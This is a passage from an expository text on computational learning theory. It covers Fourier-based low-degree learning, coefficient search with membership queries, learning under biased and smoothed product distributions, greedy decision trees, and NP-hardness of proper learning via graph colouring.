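3. Form the polynomial g(x) = Σ a_S χ_S(x), summed over these sets.
4. Label each new input x with the sign of g(x).

Let N be the number of sets with at most k bits, which is of order n^k when k is fixed. With 100 bits and k = 3, N is 166,751, while the full expansion has 2^100 coefficients, or about 10^30. The learner can use the same examples for all its estimates. A standard bound on averages of ±1 values shows that

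m = (4N/ε) ln(2N/δ)

examples bring all N estimates within √(ε/2N) of the true coefficients, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 105 million examples. For fixed k, ε and δ, the number grows like n^k log n, the order that *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) also gives. The running time is n^O(k).

To bound the error, compare g with f on a single input. If the sign of g(x) is wrong, then g(x) is either 0 or on the opposite side of 0 from f(x). Since f(x) is 1 or −1, the gap between them is at least 1, and so is its square. On all other inputs the squared gap is at least 0. The error is therefore at most the average of (f(x) − g(x))². By Parseval's theorem, applied to f − g, this average equals

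Σ_{|S|≤k} (f̂(S) − a_S)² + Σ_{|S|>k} f̂(S)².

If the estimates were exact, the first sum would be zero and the error would be at most the weight above degree k, which the algorithm leaves out. With the number of examples above, the first sum is at most N × ε/(2N) = ε/2. So if the target has weight at most ε/2 above degree k, the hypothesis has error at most ε.

For the majority of three bits and k = 1, the algorithm leaves out a weight of 0.25, so the bound on the error is 0.25. With exact coefficients, g(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), whose sign is the majority on every input, so the actual error is 0. The bound is larger because it includes gaps between the polynomial and the target that are too small to change the sign. The gap is exactly ½ on all eight inputs, so the average squared gap is 0.25, but the sign can be wrong only where the gap is at least 1.

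Long conjunctions are an easy case. The AND of ten bits has a weight of only 0.0039 above degree 0, so the learner can use k = 0, estimate one coefficient and output the always-0 hypothesis.

Some targets, such as decision trees that test at most k bits on any path, have no weight above degree k. Their coefficients are integer multiples of 2^(1−k), so the learner can recover the target exactly by estimating each coefficient to within 2^(−k) and rounding. The required accuracy doesn't depend on the number of coefficients. For 100 bits and k = 3, about 2,000 examples are enough, instead of 105 million, although the learner still has to compute 166,751 averages. O'Donnell gives a running time of n^k times a polynomial in n and 2^k.

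### Constant-depth circuits

The low-degree algorithm reduces the problem of learning a class to bounding how much weight its functions have at high degree. There was already reason to expect little such weight for constant-depth circuits, because complexity theorists had shown that small circuits of this kind cannot compute the parity of many bits, or even approximate it well. Each coefficient measures agreement with a parity, so every high-degree coefficient of such a circuit must be tiny. But there are exponentially many of these coefficients, and their squares could still add up to a large weight.

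Linial and colleagues proved that they do not. If a circuit with M gates and ℓ layers computes f, then the weight of f above degree k is at most

2M × 2^(−k^(1/ℓ)/20).

To bring this below ε/2, the learner sets k to (20 log₂(4M/ε))^ℓ. For circuits of polynomial size, k grows like a power of log n, and the running time is n raised to an exponent that also grows this way. Such quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. When n is about a million, n^(log₂ n) has about 120 digits, while 2^n has over 300,000.

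The constants are far too large for practical use. For a two-layer circuit with 1,000 gates and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a degree of about 93,500, so it gives no useful bound for inputs with fewer bits than that. *Criticality of AC0 formulae* (2022) improves the bound for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate feeds only one other gate. It proves that their weight falls exponentially in k rather than in k^(1/ℓ), though the rate still depends on the size and depth.

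The proof of the 1993 theorem uses random restrictions, which leave each bit free with probability p and fix every other bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Restrictions simplify ANDs and ORs quickly, because a single 0 makes an AND equal 0 and a single 1 makes an OR equal 1. With p = 0.1, each input to an AND is fixed to 0 with probability 0.45. The probability that none of the inputs to an AND of 20 bits is fixed to 0 is therefore 0.55^20, about one in 156,000.

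Johan Håstad's switching lemma handles the harder case of gates with few inputs. If we apply a random restriction with p = 1/(10s) to an AND of ORs, where each OR has at most s literals, then except with probability 2^(−s) the result equals an OR of ANDs with at most s literals each. This swaps the two bottom layers of the circuit, so the new ORs merge with the ORs above them and the circuit loses a layer. After one restriction for each layer, the remaining function has degree at most s, except with probability at most M × 2^(−s).

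High-degree weight would survive this process. If each bit stays free with overall probability p, a set of more than k bits keeps more than pk/2 free bits with probability at least ½. Linial and colleagues show that the weight of f on sets with more than s free bits equals the average weight of the restricted function above degree s. With s = pk/2, this means the weight of f above degree k is at most twice that average. The restricted function's total weight is at most 1, and none of it lies above degree s unless the function's degree exceeds s. The average is therefore at most the probability that the degree exceeds s, which is at most M × 2^(−s), so the weight of f above degree k is at most 2M × 2^(−s). Each layer after the first divides the share of free bits by about 10s, so k must be of order s^ℓ, which is why the bound has the exponent 1/ℓ.

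By contrast, fixing some of a parity's bits leaves the parity of all its other bits, or the negation of that parity, so the restricted function still has the highest possible degree.

Low-degree weight also means that a function is stable when single bits change. The average sensitivity of f is the expected number of bits in a random input that would each change the label if reversed alone. It equals the sum of |S| f̂(S)² over all sets S. For the majority of three bits, this sum is 1 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5. Counting directly gives the same value, because reversing a bit changes the majority exactly when the other two bits disagree, which has probability ½ for each of the three bits. For polynomial-size circuits with ℓ layers, the average sensitivity is at most of order (log n)^ℓ, while for the parity of all n bits it is n.

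Linial and colleagues noted that their algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time and works only for the uniform distribution, but that it learns a much richer class than earlier positive results covered.

### Finding large coefficients with queries

The low-degree algorithm fails completely if the target is the parity of 50 unknown bits out of 100. The only nonzero coefficient of this function, equal to 1, is at degree 50, and there are about 10^29 sets of 50 bits. *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) distinguishes between knowing which parities matter and having to find them. Membership queries make it possible to find them.

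By Parseval's theorem, any target has at most 1/τ² coefficients of size τ or more, so at most 100 when τ = 0.1. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a way to locate all of these coefficients while working on a problem in cryptography, and Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour used it for learning.

The search starts with all 2^n sets in one bucket. The learner splits the bucket into the sets that contain bit 1 and those that do not, and estimates the total weight of each half. It discards any half whose estimate is at most τ²/2, splits the rest by bit 2, and continues until each bucket contains a single set. A coefficient of size τ contributes τ² to its bucket at every stage, so the learner never discards that bucket. The estimates are accurate to within τ²/4, so every surviving bucket has weight at least τ²/4, and at most 4/τ² buckets can survive at a time. With 100 bits and τ = 0.1, O'Donnell's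 analysis gives at most 40,000 splits.

What makes this work is that the learner can estimate the weight of a bucket without listing its sets. A bucket is defined by which of the first r bits its sets contain. Let T be this part. The learner picks a random ending z for the last n − r bits and two independent random beginnings, y and y′, for the first r. It queries the target on both combined inputs and computes

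f(y, z) χ_T(y) × f(y′, z) χ_T(y′).

The average of this product is the weight of the bucket. For a fixed z, averaging f(y, z)χ_T(y) over y removes every term of f's Fourier expansion except those whose sets contain exactly T among the first r bits. This leaves a function of z whose coefficients are those in the bucket. Since y′ is chosen independently of y, averaging over y′ gives the same function again, so the product averages to the square of this function. By Parseval's theorem, the average of that square over z is the sum of the squared coefficients in the bucket.

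When the target is majority, the bucket of sets that contain bit 1 has weight ¼ + ¼ = ½, from x₁ and x₁x₂x₃. The shared ending is x₂ and x₃. If these bits are equal, the majority equals their shared value in both queries, and the product reduces to yy′, which averages 0. If they differ, the majority is y in one query and y′ in the other, so the product is always 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is also ½.

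Random examples cannot replace these queries, because the procedure needs two inputs with the same ending. Two random examples share a 50-bit ending with probability 2^(−50). A quantum learner can instead use uniform quantum examples, which let it draw a set S with probability f̂(S)², as Oliveira (2026) explains in *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime*.

Kushilevitz and Mansour applied the search to decision trees. Each leaf has a function that is 1 on inputs that reach it and 0 elsewhere. If the path to the leaf tests j bits, this function is a product of j factors of the form (1 ± x_i)/2. Multiplying it out gives 2^j coefficients of size 2^(−j), so their sizes add up to 1. A tree with s leaves is a sum of s such functions, each with a plus or minus sign, so the sizes of its coefficients add up to at most s. The coefficients smaller than ε/s have a total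 weight of at most (ε/s) × s = ε, and at most s²/ε coefficients are larger than that. For ten leaves and ε = 0.1, at most 1,000 coefficients hold at least 90% of the weight, however many bits the input has. The whole algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

With random examples alone, the low-degree algorithm takes about n^(log(s/ε)) time on the same class. This bound too depends on the uniform distribution, because a uniformly random input follows a given path of j tests with probability only 2^(−j). Cutting off the tree at depth log₂(s/ε) therefore reduces accuracy by at most ε.

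It is still unknown whether so few coefficients are enough for DNF formulas. Mansour conjectured that polynomially many coefficients carry almost all the weight of a polynomial-size DNF formula. According to *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (2026), a proof would give a polynomial-time agnostic learner for these formulas under the uniform distribution, which uses queries and works for any fixed accuracy. In the realizable setting, Jeffrey Jackson gave a polynomial-time learner without the conjecture by combining the search with boosting, which turns many weak hypotheses into an accurate one.

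### Where the argument needs uniform inputs

One step in the analysis of the low-degree algorithm holds under any distribution D: the error of the sign of g is at most the average of (f(x) − g(x))² under D. The other steps need the basis functions χ_S to be orthonormal, which requires independent bits that average 0. Without orthonormality, the average of f(x)χ_S(x) need not equal the coefficient of χ_S, and the squared distance between two functions need not equal the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. If the bits are independent but biased, a different set of basis functions restores orthonormality, as Furst, Jackson and Smith showed in 1991. Correlated bits are a more serious problem because, as Blanc and colleagues observe, the entire toolkit for uniform-distribution learning relies on independence.

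To see what goes wrong, take the majority of three bits again, but let x₁ and x₂ always be equal. Their common value and x₃ are independent fair coin tosses. Two equal votes out of three always win, so the target now agrees with x₁ on every input that can occur. A learner that averages f(x)χ_S(x) over a large sample finds these values:

| Parity | Coefficient in the polynomial | Measured correlation when x₁ = x₂ |
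|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| x₃ | ½ | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | −½ | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 2 |

None of the measured values matches its coefficient. The average for x₁ also picks up the coefficient of x₂, because x₁x₂ is now always 1 instead of averaging 0, and ½ + ½ = 1. Similarly, x₁x₂x₃ is always equal to x₃, so their coefficients of −½ and ½ cancel in both averages. In general, the measured correlation with χ_S is

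Σ_T f̂(T) E_D[χ_S(x)χ_T(x)],

which mixes the coefficient of S with those of every parity correlated with it.

In this small example, the algorithm still predicts correctly, because the function it forms, g(x) = x₁ + x₂, has the right sign on every possible input. But g's average squared distance from the target is 1, so the proof no longer guarantees anything.

With more copies, the prediction itself fails. Let the target be the majority of 101 independent fair bits, and add 100 copies of x₁ to the input. Each of the 201 bits has a correlation of about 0.08 with the target, so with k = 1 the algorithm gives them all equal weight. Together, x₁ and its copies always outweigh the other 100 bits, so the hypothesis is x₁, which has an error of about 46%. If all 201 bits were independent and uniform, the weight above degree 1 would guarantee an error of at most 36%, and the algorithm with exact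 coefficients would make no errors.

Even with membership queries, a learner's accuracy depends on the distribution. Whatever D is, the learner can query uniformly random inputs and find the target's Fourier coefficients. But the hypothesis it builds from them is accurate under the uniform distribution, and D may put most of its probability on the small fraction of inputs where it is wrong. For example, a hypothesis that always outputs 0 is almost always right about the AND of ten bits on uniform inputs, but it is often wrong when each bit is usually 1.

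A learner can correct the double counting with ordinary least-squares regression, which chooses all the coefficients of g together to minimise the average squared gap on the sample. In the example with 201 bits, regression can divide the weight of x₁ among the copies instead of giving the full weight to each. Given enough examples, it succeeds whenever some low-degree polynomial is close to the target under D. Linial and colleagues proved that such a polynomial exists for constant-depth circuits, but their proof uses restrictions that fix bits by independent fair coin tosses, and one may not exist under other distributions. *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) prove that one exists for some distributions in which the correlations between bits are weak enough.

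## What changes when the bits are independent but biased?

Most methods for uniform inputs still work when each bit has its own bias, if the learner replaces the parities with functions adjusted to those biases. Learning becomes much slower when a bit almost always takes the same value. But a moderate bias can make learning faster than under the uniform distribution, because a parity is then correlated with the individual bits it depends on.

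### A basis for biased bits

Let the bits again take the values 1 and −1, and let μ_i be the average of x_i. A fair bit has μ_i = 0, and a bit that is 1 with probability 0.8 has μ_i = 0.6. The standard deviation of x_i is σ_i = √(1 − μ_i²). The standardised bit

z_i = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i

has average 0, and its square has average 1. If μ_i = 0.6, then σ_i = 0.8, so z_i is 0.5 when x_i = 1 and −2 when x_i = −1. For each set S, the product of the z_i in S, written φ_S, takes the place of the parity χ_S.

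These products are orthonormal under the biased distribution. The proof uses independence just as it does for the parities, except that z_i² is 1 on average, while the square of a ±1 bit is always 1. Because the products are orthonormal, a learner can estimate the coefficient of φ_S by averaging f(x)φ_S(x) over random examples, and Parseval's theorem still holds.

Substituting x_i = μ_i + σ_i z_i into the old expansion gives the new one. The majority of three bits changes as follows:

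| Degree | Each coefficient, fair bits | Each coefficient, μ = 0.6 | Total weight, fair bits | Total weight, μ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.256 | 0.75 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.192 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.256 | 0.25 | 0.066 |

The substitution never raises the degree, so a decision tree that tests at most k bits on any path still has no weight above degree k.

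### What carries over, and at what cost

Furst, Jackson and Smith proved in *Improved Learning of AC0 Functions* (1991) that the low-degree algorithm, with this basis, learns constant-depth circuits under product distributions. The learner need not know the biases, since it can estimate them from the sample. The cost depends on a number β, the reciprocal of the smallest probability with which any bit takes either of its values. For fair bits β is 2, and if some bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, β is at least 10. For a circuit with M gates and ℓ layers, the learner needs

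k = (5β log₂(4M/ε))^(ℓ+2)

as its degree and

m = 64k² n^(3k) β^(2k+2) ln(4n/δ)/ε

examples. If β is fixed, this is quasi-polynomial in n, as in the uniform case. But for a two-layer circuit, raising β from 2 to 10 multiplies k by 625, and k is in the exponent of n.

The bound worsens for two reasons. First, the basis functions can take very large values. If x_i is −1 with probability 0.01, then z_i is about −10 when x_i is −1. The product of three such z values is about −1,000 on one input in a million, and a sample that contains no such input gives a poor estimate of the average. Second, random restrictions simplify circuits less. When a restriction leaves a tenth of the bits free, an AND of 20 fair bits has a one in 156,000 chance of having no input fixed to 0. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.99, that chance is 83%.

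Furst and colleagues also describe an indirect method that is much less sensitive to bias, which Umesh Vazirani found independently. Suppose a bit is 1 with probability 3/4, like the OR of two fair bits. The learner replaces each 0 with the pair 00, and each 1 with a random choice among 01, 10 and 11. All four pairs then have probability 1/4, so the new bits are fair and independent. The target becomes a slightly deeper circuit on the new bits, which the learner can learn with the uniform-distribution algorithm. The learner converts test inputs in the same way. More extreme biases need more new bits for each old one, but only in proportion to log β. The extra layers make this method slower than the direct one when the biases are moderate.

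Blanc and colleagues report that every Fourier-based learner for the uniform distribution has a counterpart for product distributions. In *Learning and smoothed analysis*, Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng (2009) extend the membership-query search for large Fourier coefficients to product distributions, with complexity that does not depend on the biases. Halfspaces are stable under small amounts of noise on uniform inputs and, according to *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), on inputs from general product distributions too.

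### How bias helps to find a parity

Under the uniform distribution, a parity on a set S of two or more bits has zero correlation with each of those bits. Now let every bit have the same average μ, with σ = √(1 − μ²). The parity is

χ_S(x) = Π (μ + σz_i), over the bits i in S.

Multiplying this out gives each subset T of S the coefficient σ^|T| μ^(|S|−|T|). The correlation of the parity with one of its own standardised bits is therefore

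σμ^(|S|−1).

For three bits with μ = 0.2, so that each is 1 with probability 0.6, this is 0.98 × 0.04, or about 0.039. For any bit outside S it is exactly 0. An average over m examples typically differs from its true value by about 1/√m, so this error falls to 0.039 at about 650 examples. A learner needs roughly 40,000 examples to separate the three relevant bits from the 97 others with 99% confidence. But it computes only 100 averages, while a search through every set of three bits would have to consider 161,700 sets. For a parity of ten bits out of 1,000, the learner computes 1,000 averages, while the search would have to consider about 10^23 sets.

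If the bias is small, the signal shrinks quickly as the parity includes more bits. With μ = 0.2 and ten bits, the formula gives about 4 trillion examples. With μ = 1/√2, which Kalai and colleagues use as an illustration, every subset of S has a coefficient of 2^(−|S|/2), so for ten bits about 1,000 examples reduce the variation to the size of the signal. Gaussian elimination can find a parity without using the bias, but it does not extend to general juntas or decision trees, where correlations with single bits are also useful.

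Bias does not always produce such correlations. Let the target be 1 when exactly one of three bits is 1, and let each bit be 1 with probability 1/3. If the first bit is 1, the label is 1 only when the other two bits are both 0, which has probability 4/9. If the first bit is 0, the label is 1 only when exactly one of the others is 1, which also has probability 4/9. The first bit is therefore uncorrelated with the label, and by symmetry so are the other two. A small change in the bias can break this balance. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.4 instead, the two values become 0.36 and 0.48, so each bit is correlated with the label.

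### Learning under most product distributions

An adversary who knows the target can choose biases that cancel the correlations exactly. Smoothed analysis weakens this adversary by adding a small random change to the chosen biases. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the approach to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is usually fast, although it is slow on some contrived problems.

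*Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions* (Kalai and Teng, 2008) applies smoothed analysis to learning. An adversary chooses a decision tree with s leaves and, for each bit, a probability between 2c and 1 − 2c, where c is a constant below 1/4. Each probability then moves by an independent random amount between −c and c, and the learner receives examples from the resulting distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random changes and the examples, the learner's hypothesis has error at most ε. The running time and number of examples are polynomial in n, s, 1/ε and 1/δ.

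The result covers, for instance, probabilities drawn at random between 0.49 and 0.51. Kalai and Teng knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns such trees from random examples when every probability is exactly 0.5. They also point out that the random change must not be too small, because learning is probably as hard as under the uniform distribution if every probability is within about 1/√n of 0.5. This is consistent with the parity formula, by which a parity of k bits requires about n^(k−1) examples when μ = 1/√n.

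This guarantee is weaker than a distribution-family guarantee, because for each tree it exempts a small fraction of the family. The exempted distributions depend on the tree, so any given distribution may be bad for some trees. The number of examples is also polynomial in 1/δ, while most PAC bounds grow only with ln(1/δ). A larger sample lets the learner detect weaker correlations, but the fraction of random changes that make it fail falls slowly as the sample grows.

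The algorithm finds sets of bits with large coefficients by adding one bit at a time. It starts with the empty set, tries adding each bit to each set it has kept, and keeps the enlarged set if its estimated coefficient is at least m^(−1/3). For the parity of three bits with μ = 0.2, sets of one, two and three of those bits have coefficients 0.039, 0.192 and 0.941, so the algorithm can reach the full set through its subsets. Kalai and Teng call the sets the algorithm needs gingerbread features, and the subsets leading to them breadcrumbs.

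The breadcrumbs usually exist because the coefficient of a subset is a polynomial in the random changes, whose leading coefficient is, up to scaling, the coefficient of the larger set. A polynomial with a large leading coefficient is rarely close to zero. More precisely, if a polynomial of degree d is linear in each variable and has a coefficient of size at least 1 on some term of degree d, then its value at a random point with coordinates between −1 and 1 is within τ of zero with probability at most 2^d √τ. Because of the factor 2^d, the method works only for sets of O(log n) bits. This is enough for polynomial-size decision trees, because inputs rarely follow a path much longer than that when no bit is too biased.

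Kalai and colleagues extended the result to DNF formulas and to agnostic learning of decision trees, again with polynomial bounds. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms for both problems needed membership queries and used boosting, which does not fit smoothed analysis well. The first weak hypothesis depends on the biases, so the next round's target does too, but the argument requires a target chosen before the biases are randomly changed.

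Their alternative is to recover the formula from its large coefficients alone. Let f be a DNF formula with t terms and values 0 and 1, and let g be any function with values between 0 and 1. If every Fourier coefficient of g is within γ of the corresponding coefficient of f, then the average of |f(x) − g(x)| under the uniform distribution is at most (2t + 1)γ. With ten terms and γ = 0.001, for example, the average is at most 0.021. The bound holds because the absolute values of a single term's coefficients add up to 1, which keeps small differences between the coefficients of f and g from accumulating, even though there are exponentially many coefficients. The learner therefore only needs to find a function whose coefficients match its estimates of f's coefficients. A similar argument applies under biased distributions.

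### Greedy decision trees

Bias affects not only these theoretical algorithms but also ID3, C4.5 and CART, popular programs that build a decision tree from the top down. At each node they choose the bit with the largest gain, which is the reduction in the impurity of the labels. One common measure of impurity is 4p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of examples with label 1. It is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same.

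Suppose the target is the parity of two bits out of n. Under the uniform distribution, splitting on any single bit leaves the labels evenly divided, so every bit has zero gain, including the two relevant ones. Blanc, Lange and colleagues explain in *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) that a greedy program may then build a tree of depth proportional to n before it does better than guessing, even though a tree of depth two computes the target. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) turns this into a lower bound on the sample size. With 101 bits and up to about 8 million examples, a greedy tree still has at least half the expected squared error of a constant prediction.

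If each bit is instead 1 with probability 0.6, the parity is 1 with probability 0.48, and the impurity is 0.9984. Splitting on either relevant bit lowers the impurity to 0.96 on both sides. The gain is therefore 0.0384, the square of the correlation σμ, while irrelevant bits still have a gain of 0. After a split on one relevant bit, the other determines the label.

In *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions*, Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019) proved that, for two classes of functions, ID3 with high probability outputs a tree with zero error from polynomially many examples. Both results assume that every bit's probability of being 1 stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. For parities of at most log n bits, it is enough that each probability also differs from 1/2 by at least a constant c, with no randomness in the biases. For arbitrary juntas on at most log n bits, the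 probabilities must be randomly perturbed, as in Kalai and Teng's model. The polynomials are large. When each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the bound for parities of log₂ n bits grows roughly like n^12.

The proof shows that the program never splits on an irrelevant bit. Because the bits are independent, an irrelevant bit is uncorrelated with the label at every node. Its measured gain is therefore close to zero, and with a large enough sample it is distinguishable from the gain of a relevant bit. A tree that tests only the k relevant bits has at most 2^k leaves, and it stops growing only when every leaf has a single label.

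Brutzkus and colleagues conjectured that the same would hold for all targets with decision trees of depth log n, which can depend on many more than log n bits. Blanc and colleagues refuted this two years later. In their construction, k address values select one of 2^k memory bits, and the label is the selected bit. Each address value is the parity of many input bits, called address bits. A shallow tree can compute the address and then look up one memory bit. But the gain of an address bit is at most of order 0.16^k, while that of a memory bit is at least of order 0.25^k, so a greedy program tests memory bits first. These give little information about the label without some information about the address, so the program needs a tree of depth at least 2^k to reach high accuracy. This happens under every product distribution whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so random changes to the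 biases do not help. A similar construction makes greedy trees fail in the agnostic setting, even when the target is very close to a junta.

The failure is specific to the greedy rule. These targets have trees of size polynomial in the number of input bits, so Kalai and Teng's algorithm learns them in polynomial time under most product distributions. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a program that looks ahead, judging each possible split by the accuracy of the greedy tree that would follow it. On a target built from a parity of uniform bits, the program reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε, while the accuracy of the purely greedy tree stays within ε of 1/2.

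### Gradient descent

Brutzkus and colleagues also asked whether gradient descent on neural networks can learn juntas in the smoothed setting. Uniform inputs are difficult for gradient descent for a similar reason. Early in training, its updates depend largely on how single bits correlate with the label, and for a parity these correlations are zero. According to *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), gradient descent with limited precision needs n^Ω(k) steps to learn a parity of k out of n independent uniform bits.

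In *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) answered the question positively for constant k. They draw each μ_i at random between −η and η and train a two-layer network one layer at a time. If η is also constant, about n² examples are enough to learn any function of k bits, up to logarithmic factors. This number grows like η^(−Ω(k)) as η shrinks, and for very small η it matches the uniform case, where the worst targets need about n^(k−1) examples. For every fixed choice of biases, some targets still need more than n² examples.

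Another experiment used a more ordinary training procedure, in which all the weights changed together. The target was x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ on 50 bits. With fair bits, the error fell quickly at first, since x₁ alone correlates with the target, and then plateaued. With larger random biases, the plateaus gradually disappeared and the network learned faster.

Some training schemes introduce bias on purpose. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), the network trains first on strongly biased inputs, which reveal which bits the parity depends on, and then on inputs closer to uniform. This requires a source of labelled examples from any product distribution the trainer chooses. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) starts from a mixture of uniform and biased examples and selects the biased ones by counting the 1s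 in each input.

### The objection to independence

All these results let the biases vary but require the bits to be independent, and real features seldom are. Kalai and colleagues give the example of predicting diabetes from age, height and weight, which are correlated because children are shorter and lighter than adults. Their other example is spam detection, with one bit for each word that may appear in an email. Suppose emails contain 200 different words on average. If the bits were independent, the standard deviation of this count would be at most √200, or about 14, whatever the individual biases. Nearly every email would then contain between 160 and 240 different words, but real emails range from a few words to many hundreds.

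Randomly changing the biases does not answer this objection, because the bits are still independent, as the proofs require. If an irrelevant bit is correlated with relevant ones, it may have a larger gain than they do, and a greedy tree may split on it first. Kalai and Teng suggested starting from an arbitrary distribution and flipping each bit with a small random probability, but noted that their techniques would not work in that setting.

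The 2009 paper does treat one simple kind of correlation. Each example gets its own number p, drawn at random from an interval around 1/2, and each bit is then 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Examples with a high p have more 1s, just as long emails contain more words. Decision trees of depth O(log n) are learnable in polynomial time under this distribution. But all the correlation comes from p, so the model can represent how emails vary in length but not which words tend to appear together.

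## Why is learning under every distribution so hard to compute?

A distribution-free learner must succeed under every distribution, including one that puts all its probability on a short list of inputs. If the list has M equally likely entries, a single mistake gives an error of 1/M, so a learner must label the whole list correctly to get its error below 1/M. An adversary can choose the list so that any rule that fits it and has the form the learner must use contains the solution to a hard problem. Choosing a simple concept class does not prevent this, because the difficulty comes from the list.

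A learner can see every label and still lack the time to find a rule that fits them. This obstacle differs from the one behind the sample-size bounds, where the adversary won because the learner had not seen enough labels.

### From colouring a graph to learning a formula

In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant turned graph colouring into a learning problem. To 3-colour a graph is to give each node one of three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph can be 3-coloured is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

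Servedio gives the reduction in a simple form. The inputs have one bit for each node. Each node gives a positive example, with a 0 at that node and 1s elsewhere, and each edge gives a negative example, with 0s at its two ends. For a graph with four nodes and every edge except the one between 1 and 4, the list is:

| Part of the graph | Inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 1 |
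| Edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 | 0011, 0101, 1001, 1010, 1100 | 0 |

A 3-colouring of the graph gives a DNF formula with three terms that fits this list. Colour nodes 1 and 4 red, node 2 green and node 3 blue. For each colour, take the AND of the bits of all nodes that do not have that colour:

(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄).

A node's example has only one bit that is 0, and the term for that node's colour leaves that bit out, so the term is true. An edge's example has two bits that are 0, and their nodes have different colours, so every term contains at least one of those bits and is false.

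Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the list gives a 3-colouring. We first remove the negations. A term with two negated bits is false on every positive example, since these contain only one 0, so we can drop it. A term whose only negated bit is x_i can be true on just one positive example, the one for node i. We can replace it with the AND of all the other bits, which is true only on that example and the string of all 1s, neither of which is a negative example. We then colour each node according to the first term that is true on its example. That term cannot contain the node's bit. If two nodes joined by an edge had the same colour, their term would contain neither of their bits, so it would be true on the edge's example, which is negative.

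If we add the missing edge, the graph needs four colours. The new edge adds the input 0110 to the list as a negative example. The formula above labels this input 1, so it no longer fits, and no other three-term formula fits all ten examples.

Suppose a polynomial-time proper learner for three-term DNF formulas existed. To 3-colour a graph with n nodes and m edges, we would write out the n + m examples, give the learner random draws from this list, and set ε to 1/(n + m + 1), which is 0.1 for the first graph. If the graph has a 3-colouring, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a formula that fits the whole list, and we can read a colouring from that formula. If the graph has none, the learner cannot output such a formula, and we can detect this quickly by checking its output against the list. The procedure takes polynomial time because 1/ε is only n + m + 1. Such a learner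 would therefore imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering yes. Most researchers believe the two classes differ.

Knowing the distribution would not help the learner, because whoever runs the reduction already has the full list of labelled examples. But the argument depends on which distribution is used. For a graph with 99 nodes, 33 of each colour, each term of the formula has 66 literals. The hypothesis that always outputs 0 is therefore almost perfect under the uniform distribution, even though it is wrong on every node's example in the list.

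Pitt and Valiant obtain the same result for DNF formulas with only two terms, for read-once formulas, and for halfspaces with weights restricted to 0 or 1. For k of at least 4, learning a target with k terms is still hard when the learner may output a formula with 2k − 3 terms. According to Servedio, later work showed that even a two-term target is hard to learn when the learner must output a k-term formula, for any constant k, and needs an accuracy of only 1/2 + 1/k.

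### The same class with a freer output

All of these results restrict what the learner may output. Three-term DNF formulas become easy to learn if the learner may output a 3-CNF, which is an AND of clauses that each OR at most three literals. Pitt and Valiant credit this observation to R. Boppana. ORing one literal from each of the three terms gives a clause, and by the distributive law, the AND of all such clauses is equivalent to the original formula. The target is therefore a 3-CNF, so the learner can treat every possible clause as a new bit and run the elimination algorithm for conjunctions.

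On the four-node graph, this algorithm starts with all clauses of up to three literals and deletes those that are false on a positive example. A clause such as (x₁ OR x₂) survives because no positive example has two 0s. Once the algorithm has seen all four positive examples, its hypothesis labels an input 1 exactly when it contains at most one 0, which is correct for every example in the list. The algorithm ignores negative examples, so it outputs the same hypothesis for the graph with the extra edge, and that hypothesis is correct for every example in that list too. Only one of the two graphs has a 3-colouring, so the reduction fails because the algorithm's output doesn't show whether a graph has one.

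The larger class requires more data. With 100 bits, there are about 1.3 million clauses. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the counting bound guarantees success with about 9.2 million examples, while about 3,300 would be enough for a learner that could search through all three-term formulas.

Kearns and Valiant conclude in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a hardness proof for one form of hypothesis does not settle whether a class is learnable. Settling the question requires either a learning algorithm or a hardness proof that covers every hypothesis a computer can evaluate quickly.

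### Hardness for every form of output

An unrestricted learner may predict well without producing a solution to the original NP-complete problem, as the 3-CNF example shows. Proofs that cover every form of output therefore start from problems that researchers believe are hard on randomly chosen instances, where predicting well should itself be impossible.

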